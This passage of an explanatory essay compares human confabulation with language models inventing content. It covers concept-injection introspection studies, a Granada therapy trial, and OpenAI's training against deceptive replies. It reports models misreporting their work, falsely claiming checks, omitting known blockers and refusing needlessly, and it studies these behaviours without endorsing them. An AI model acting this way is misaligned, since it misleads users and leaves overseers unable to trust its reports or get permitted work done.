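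Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles studies of choice blindness. He asked a model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the forced reply, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not only on the written conversation. The reason it gave was still false, because Lindsey had forced the word.

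### Detecting something without knowing what

The main objection to the first experiment is that injections may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the objection is correct for small models. Injections made them more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and this bias was large enough to explain all of their apparent detection.

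Questions that don't call for a yes or no avoid this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asked the model where it was. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing. They did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position instead of injecting it, so an out-of-place word wasn't enough to explain the result.

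A model can also detect an injection without knowing what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models and found that they could often tell that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. They then tended to name something common and concrete, such as "apple". In Lindsey's study, "apple" was also one of the two most common false alarms from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, so the word seems to be a default guess. This is probably the closest the experiments come to the man with the shovel, since the model has some sign that something is there and supplies the content on its own.

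*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found an even larger difference between detecting an injection and naming the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, reported an injection in 61% of trials with an injected concept, 9% of trials with a random injection and none of the trials without an injection. It named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. It did so more often, in 8.7% of trials, when the researchers just asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts. The count required an exact match, so it would have missed close synonyms. Gemma 3 27B was the only model that named concepts more often when asked about its thoughts.

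Lindsey had argued that detecting an injected concept is more interesting than naming it, because the concept tends to come out in the text anyway. Lederman and Mahowald's timing results fit this view. The models they tested needed fewer tokens to report an injection than to name the right concept, and gave wrong names earlier than right ones. A correct name may therefore partly result from the injection pushing the text towards the concept as the model writes.

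The ability to detect injections appears to depend on post-training. None of the base models that Lindsey tested detected injections at a rate higher than their false-alarm rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found detection strongest when models responded as trained assistants, without false alarms. Direct training can make detection much more reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught a seven-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model then identified "volcano", a concept that hadn't appeared in its training. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a larger model with similar training detected 95.5% of injections without a false alarm. The paper warns that such training may install a mechanism for this task alone, which would reveal little about whether a model can report the states it has in ordinary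 use.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models without such training can also detect injections, and asks what this detection consists of. A model might represent the fact that it is having an unusual thought. Or it might just react to irregular activity, and write that it detects a thought because the prompt used those words. Someone who reads a garbled sentence can say that something is wrong without examining their own mind, and a model may do no more than that. Lindsey's results don't distinguish between these explanations. He suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and acknowledges that he hasn't directly shown that the models represent their own states.

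### A report or a good guess

A true statement about an internal state can still be a guess. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had carried the 1, its explanation would have been correct, but a bystander could have guessed the same thing, because most people learn to add that way.

People know that they are hungry without watching themselves eat, whereas others have to infer it. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. One way to test whether a model has it is to check whether an outside observer given the same evidence can answer equally well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A different model that read the same sentence could infer the temperature just as well, so the first model didn't need special access to itself.

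Other comparisons have had mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than another model trained to predict that same behaviour. However, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. People also fall short of privileged access. In Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, which the survey also cites, people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices.

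A second method is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Concept injection makes this test possible, but the result isn't conclusive on its own. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites the concern that a model can report a state accurately without the report depending on it. For instance, an injection could cause the state and the report through separate routes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore looks for computation that a model uses both to make a decision and to describe it.

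Steering can also change what a model writes without changing its account of the situation. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) tried to make a model believe, using ordinary concept vectors, that the user had asked for a haiku on a different topic. In the attempt that came closest, the model wrote about a semiconductor but still correctly reported that the user wanted a haiku about an antibiotic. Stronger injections made it repeat itself before they changed its account of the request. Only a different method of altering internal activity planted the false belief, and the models then invented claims to defend it.

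Researchers could apply the same approach to 36 + 59. They can already replace the feature that supplies the last digit, and they could also suppress the rough estimate. If the model still described carrying a 1 after every change, its explanation would not depend on how it had reached the answer. If the explanation changed to match, researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the model had worked backwards from the changed answer.

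## What has reduced the errors in patients and in models

Arguing with a confabulating patient rarely works. Relatives can seldom prove what happened, and the patient may reply with another false story or trust his own memory more than he trusts them. Triviño and colleagues thought correction would work better if a therapist corrected every error with proof at hand. They tried this at a hospital in Granada, and 13 of the 15 patients treated stopped acting on their false beliefs.

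### A trial in Granada

Between 2013 and 2015, the hospital's neuropsychology service treated about 500 people with brain injuries. The researchers identified 24 who had confabulated spontaneously for at least three months without improving. They excluded two who gave no false answers in Dalla Barba's interview and two who had trouble staying alert. The remaining 20 were aged 35 to 86, and all acted on their confabulations. Those who could walk tried to leave for work. Some who were paralysed on one side tried to get up and do housework, and staff had to restrain them to prevent falls.

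The head of the neuropsychology department assigned the first patients in turn to immediate treatment or to a three-week waiting list. Some patients on the waiting list went home before they could complete the treatment, so the researchers later put patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treated those from other towns and villages at once. Neither method was random, but the two groups of ten were similar in age, education and test results. Five patients on the waiting list later had the treatment.

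Treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patient tried to remember 12 items. Some sessions used words and pictures, some used news stories and celebrities' faces, and others used photographs and events from the patient's or the therapist's life. The patient recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each one. The therapist then went through every answer and showed the original items again, so that the patient could see each mistake. She also told the patient that not answering was better than guessing. A penalty for wrong answers could teach a language model the same thing.

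Before and after the three weeks, patients did three similar sessions with new items and no feedback. The table gives the average totals per patient:

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Wrong about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

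Confabulations fell in one group and rose in the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The five patients who were treated after waiting also improved, to an average of 11.0 confabulations.

The improvement extended to daily life. At the end of the three weeks, all ten patients on the waiting list were still acting on their confabulations. Of the 15 who had the treatment, only two still did, and they did so occasionally. Before treatment, ten of the 15 had also insisted that something existed twice, such as their house or the hospital. None did afterwards, although the sessions had not dealt with this belief.

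These reports came from relatives and therapists who knew the patient was being treated. The waiting group had no sessions, so some of the benefit could have come from regular attention. The researchers also analysed their data after six patients per group, before recruiting the rest, and acknowledge that this could have biased the result. They registered the trial only after they had the results. Still, it would take a lot of bias to explain a drop from 30 confabulations to 8.

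It is much less certain that the gains last. The researchers retested only five treated patients, once each. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months. Triviño and colleagues write that the effect persisted beyond 18 months, but only one patient's result supports this. The three-month average is higher than the whole group's average of 8.1 just after treatment. Some patients may have relapsed, or these three may have improved less to begin with.

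### What recovered in three weeks

The patients' memory remained very poor after treatment. Triviño and colleagues argue that if the injury had destroyed all the processes involved in confabulation, three weeks would have been too short to restore them. They infer that the patients could still check their memories but weren't doing so.

In the researchers' account, a cue normally activates several competing memories. If two fit about equally well, the conflict prompts the person to search further and check. In a confabulating patient, one memory is selected too early, without serious competition, so nothing prompts a check and the patient feels certain. The treatment may have taught patients to check even when they felt no conflict. This fits the researchers' observation that patients were unsure of the few confabulations they still produced.

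Patients looked at pictures in a similar way. One test showed them objects with a part missing, such as a table without one of its legs. Almost all the patients failed to notice the missing part and said instead that the table lacked a tablecloth or a vase. They seem to have based their answer on a detail that caught their attention before they had looked at the whole picture.

Schnider also places the fault early, before a person consciously recognizes a memory. Triviño and colleagues didn't give patients his picture task, so it is unclear whether the treatment improved reality filtering or helped patients compensate for its failure. Testing patients on the task's second run before and after treatment could help tell which. If they stopped trying to leave for work but their false positives stayed high, the filter would still be faulty and patients would be compensating through deliberate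 checking.

### Diaries, calendars and memory books

An alternative is to give the patient a reliable record to consult. Brooks (2022), in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, reviewed 13 studies of psychological and social treatments for confabulation after brain injury. Seven of the studies used aids such as diaries, calendars, memory books, timers or planners, but always combined them with other help, so nobody knows how much the aids contributed.

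Ten of the 13 were case studies, and natural recovery makes some of them hard to interpret. One 51-year-old man learned to check his beliefs against a diary. After five weeks he no longer acted on his confabulations, and he and his wife had stopped arguing about them. But his treatment began only seven weeks after surgery on a burst or weakened artery, when many such patients are still improving on their own. The case of a 24-year-old man is better evidence, because his head injury was three and a half years old. He logged events in a calendar and used a "Sherlock Holmes" checklist to work out which of the events he remembered had really happened. Over 18 weeks he became less confused and distressed, and his family reported that he confabulated less often.

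Patients can also manage daily life better while still confabulating. In a study of people with burst aneurysms, therapists used time planners, reminders and repeated practice of everyday tasks. The patients needed less supervision afterwards, but eight of 13 continued to confabulate. Triviño and colleagues decided against diaries because patients may be unable to read or write, forget what a diary is for, or see no need for one. The last problem is the most awkward, because a patient who is sure he is at work has no reason to look up where he is.

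Some therapists avoid confronting patients at all. In one study that Brooks reviewed, staff in a care facility used errorless learning to teach people with Korsakoff's syndrome two practical tasks. They supplied the right information in advance and avoided questions that might draw out a mistake. Provoked confabulations fell significantly, but spontaneous ones didn't change. This is what one would expect if the method mainly gave patients fewer questions to answer falsely.

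*Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022), an earlier review, found ten types of treatment, most of which reduced or eliminated confabulations. It also rated most of the studies as poor quality. Doctors are probably more likely to publish cases in which the patient improved, so the number of successes is little help in choosing a treatment.

### Putting the date in the system prompt

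A date in the system prompt is a language model's nearest equivalent to a calendar on the wall. It takes one short line, which software can insert automatically. In the Stanford experiments, a date in the prompt was enough to make several models state the right year almost every time, even when the tense of their verbs still implied a different year.

Like a diary, the line helps only if the model relies on it. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its context but cited it in its reasoning as evidence that it was being tested. The line can also go out of date. If software writes the date only at the start of a conversation and the user returns a week later, the model has the wrong date from a source that developers train it to trust. Dating every message would avoid this and show the model how much time had passed.

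Software that calls a model directly may not give it the date. The model could still estimate the year, in the way described for GPT-5, if it had learned its own training cutoff, which developers publish.

The model also has to decide when an estimate is good enough. OpenAI writes in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. A model that applied this general approach to a missing date could put a likely year at the top of a draft letter and mention that it had guessed, but it should ask before booking a flight for "next Friday".

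### Rewarding a model for admitting a problem

A date in the prompt can't help a model notice that an image is missing. OpenAI tried to train this ability directly in gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

OpenAI built these tasks around situations that earlier reasoning models had handled badly. In some coding tasks, the model lacked network access or special hardware, or the job was too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool the model needed, such as its web browser, or made the tool return error codes. It also removed important content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about.

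OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. For AbstentionBench, it reported recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which rose from 44% to 53%. The table shows the remainder, so that lower is better in every row:

| Failure | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive reply when the image was missing | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Deceptive reply when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
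| Deceptive reply to an impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| No abstention on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench covers more kinds of problem, including questions that leave out a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The gain there was much smaller, which suggests that GPT-5 learned to recognize missing images and broken tools better than a lack of information in general.

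But AbstentionBench may also be harder for other reasons. When a tool returns an error code, the context contains an explicit sign of the problem. A question with a false premise can look just like an ordinary question, and a model needs the relevant knowledge to recognize that the premise is false.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA give another indication of how far the training spread. The shares that were neither right nor wrong must be abstentions:

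| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The model that had learned to report a missing image still answered 95% of these questions and got about two-fifths of its answers wrong. So the ability to detect that something is missing from the context doesn't seem to bring much ability to detect that a fact is missing from the weights. The smaller model abstained on about half of the questions, but OpenAI describes training on impossible tasks only for the larger model, so those abstentions may have another cause.

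### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has published similar results for later models but has changed the tests, so the results can't be combined into one series. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced in July as the company's flagship.

One test used coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen because models are prone to misreport their work on them, for example by falsely claiming to have checked something. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. In the other test, the models were given a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

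A tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. It can't be multiplied by GPT-5's improvement over o3, because the tests are different. Both comparisons used maximum reasoning effort, so the ratios may not hold at the settings most people use. OpenAI also left out the standard instructions its products contain to prevent such behaviour, so the errors should be more common in the test than in those products. No missing-image test accompanied these two to update the 9% figure for GPT-5.

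Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that Astra's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations (Fortune, 2026). That makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a change in a score comes from the model or the test.

Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) again included a test with a broken search tool, along with one called "Blocker Deception".

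The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), also has a section on blocker deception. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

This last failure differs from describing an image that nobody sent, because a model that mentions an obstacle in its reasoning but not in its report had the necessary information. Better checking of what is in the context wouldn't be enough to fix this. A fix would probably require a reward for complete reports and a grader that can detect incomplete ones.

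### Why GPT-5 passed one missing-image test and did badly on another

GPT-5 gave a deceptive reply to only 9% of OpenAI's questions with missing images. Yet it was one of the models that, on average, confidently answered more than 60% of the 200 mirage questions. Differences in the prompts, the models and the scoring could all have contributed to this gap.

OpenAI took its questions from CharXiv, a test of chart reading, and removed the images. The mirage questions covered many other kinds of image. A question about a value in a particular chart often gives few hints about the answer, while a question about a chest X-ray suggests likely diagnoses. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images, so its test resembled the training.

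The instructions may matter more than the subject. In the mirage experiments, adding one sentence about visual evidence made most models answer confidently nearly every time. OpenAI's test was easier if its prompts implied less strongly that an image was present. GPT-5 may have learned to notice a missing image without learning to contradict a user who says there is one.

"GPT-5" is also a name for several models. OpenAI's 9% is for gpt-5-thinking, but in ChatGPT a router sends most questions to a faster model. Developers can choose between versions and set how much a model reasons. Later models in the family were trained differently, so a result for GPT-5 may not hold for GPT-5.4, which gave a diagnosis about half the time in Vohra's experiment when the medical image was missing.

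The two tests also counted different things: OpenAI looked for misrepresentation, and the mirage test for replies without any doubt or mention of a missing image. Here is how some invented replies would probably fare under each definition:

| Reply | OpenAI's definition | Mirage test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't see an image." | Not counted | Not counted |
| "The plate in the photo reads BKT 4071." | Counted | Counted |
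| "The plate in the photo probably reads BKT 4071." | Counted | Not counted |
| "Texas plates have a white background." | Not counted | Counted |

Scoring can't explain the whole difference, since both definitions should count GPT-5's detailed description of a non-existent microscope slide. The prompts seem the most likely cause, because changing them had a large effect in the mirage experiments. Someone could check this by giving the same version of GPT-5 both sets of questions, with and without a false statement that an image is attached, and scoring every reply both ways.

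### Training a model to state its confidence

Rewarding a model for admitting a problem teaches it to choose between answering and declining. A developer can also train it to say how likely its answer is to be right. One way is to use the Brier score, a rule that originally served to grade weather forecasts. If a model states confidence c, it receives a penalty of

(c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected penalty is then

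p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence c, so the expected penalty is smallest when c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.30 if its stated confidence is always 100%, and 0.21 if it is always 70%.

This rule also rewards a model for working out which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose the same model is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the rest. If it states 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and its average penalty is 0.21. The average penalty falls to 0.12 if it instead states 100% for the first half and 40% for the second.

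For the current date, the result depends on which date the grader treats as correct. If every training example takes place in 2025, a model can avoid all penalties by stating 2025 with complete confidence, but it will be confidently wrong from January 2026. To avoid this, the developer would have to set the examples in the period when people will use the model. With the even spread of use assumed earlier for GPT-5, 60% of conversations fall in 2026 and 40% in 2025. A model that answers "2026" would then minimize its expected penalty by stating 60% confidence, which gives a penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty.

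Calibrated confidence also doesn't prevent a model from describing an image it never received. GPT-5.1 got 44% of the microscopy questions right without the slides. If it had stated 44% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but it could still have supported those answers with made-up cell structures. To catch this, the grader would have to check any claims about the image as well as the answer.

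### Needless refusals

A model that declined every request would never invent the contents of a missing file and would score 100% on recall in AbstentionBench, but it would be useless. A test of missing information therefore also needs complete requests, to measure how often a model declines when nothing is missing.

Even a low rate of such mistakes can matter, because most requests are complete. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions about images and the image is missing from 100 of them. At the rates OpenAI measured, o3 would give a deceptive reply to 87 of those 100 and GPT-5 to nine, which is 78 fewer. But if GPT-5's training also made it overlook or doubt the image in 1% of the other 9,900 cases, it would wrongly decline 99 times. The change could still be worthwhile, because a user can usually deal with a needless refusal by sending the image again, whereas an invented diagnosis may go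 unnoticed. We can't tell from OpenAI's deception rates and recall figure whether the training had this effect.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, but this finding is mainly about sensitive topics, where a model may mistake an innocent question for a dangerous one. A model could improve at this and still ask for attachments it already has.

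### Better checking or just more caution

Feedback on errors could make patients and models more reluctant to answer, or better at telling true answers from false ones. The first change should reduce both right and wrong answers, while the second should remove mainly wrong ones.

The Granada patients fit the second description. Treated patients gave an average of 52.0 answers before treatment and 50.7 after, counting both confabulations and correct answers. The share that was correct rose from 42% to 84%. Patients on the waiting list gave more answers the second time, and the correct share fell slightly, from 41% to 38%.

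Checking alone can't supply a correct answer that the patient doesn't remember, so something else must have contributed to the near doubling of correct answers. Patients may have rejected their first thought and kept searching. They may also have paid more attention to the items, as the therapist had told them to, or become used to this kind of task.

Word-list tests, which weren't part of the treatment, help to separate these effects. The table gives averages for all 15 treated patients:

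| Word-list test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right words recalled after a long delay | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| False words in free recall | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Right words recognized, out of 16 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| False words "recognized" | 12.5 | 7.4 |

Patients produced far fewer false memories but hardly any more true ones. The improved checking therefore seems to have carried over to a new task, while the gain in correct answers largely did not. Mere reluctance to say "yes" wouldn't explain this result, because patients would then have recognized fewer of the right words too. However, the researchers didn't repeat the word lists at the end of the waiting period, so they can't rule out that patients did better because they had taken the test before.

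The results for models are more mixed. GPT-5's largest gains came on problems like those in its training, and its gain on AbstentionBench was modest, which looks more like caution in familiar cases. The small models' results on SimpleQA suggest the opposite. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. Its successor declined that many and still got 22% right, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The two models differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to declining at random.

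Triviño and colleagues' idea of an unused checking ability may also apply to some models. Nguyen and colleagues found that models' internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than the models' choices about whether to answer did. Training could then improve those choices without giving the models new information about what they know. But more accurate feedback doesn't always improve performance. When GPT-3.5 received feedback from a program on exactly which of its actions had failed, its notes became much more accurate, but it solved hardly any more tasks.

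A stricter test for models would use kinds of missing information that weren't used in training. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after the model's training had finished, but it doesn't report doing the same for the tests of deception. A developer could train a model on missing images and broken tools, then test it on a document that was lost when the software shortened a long conversation. Half of the test conversations should still contain the document, so a model can't pass by asking for it every time.
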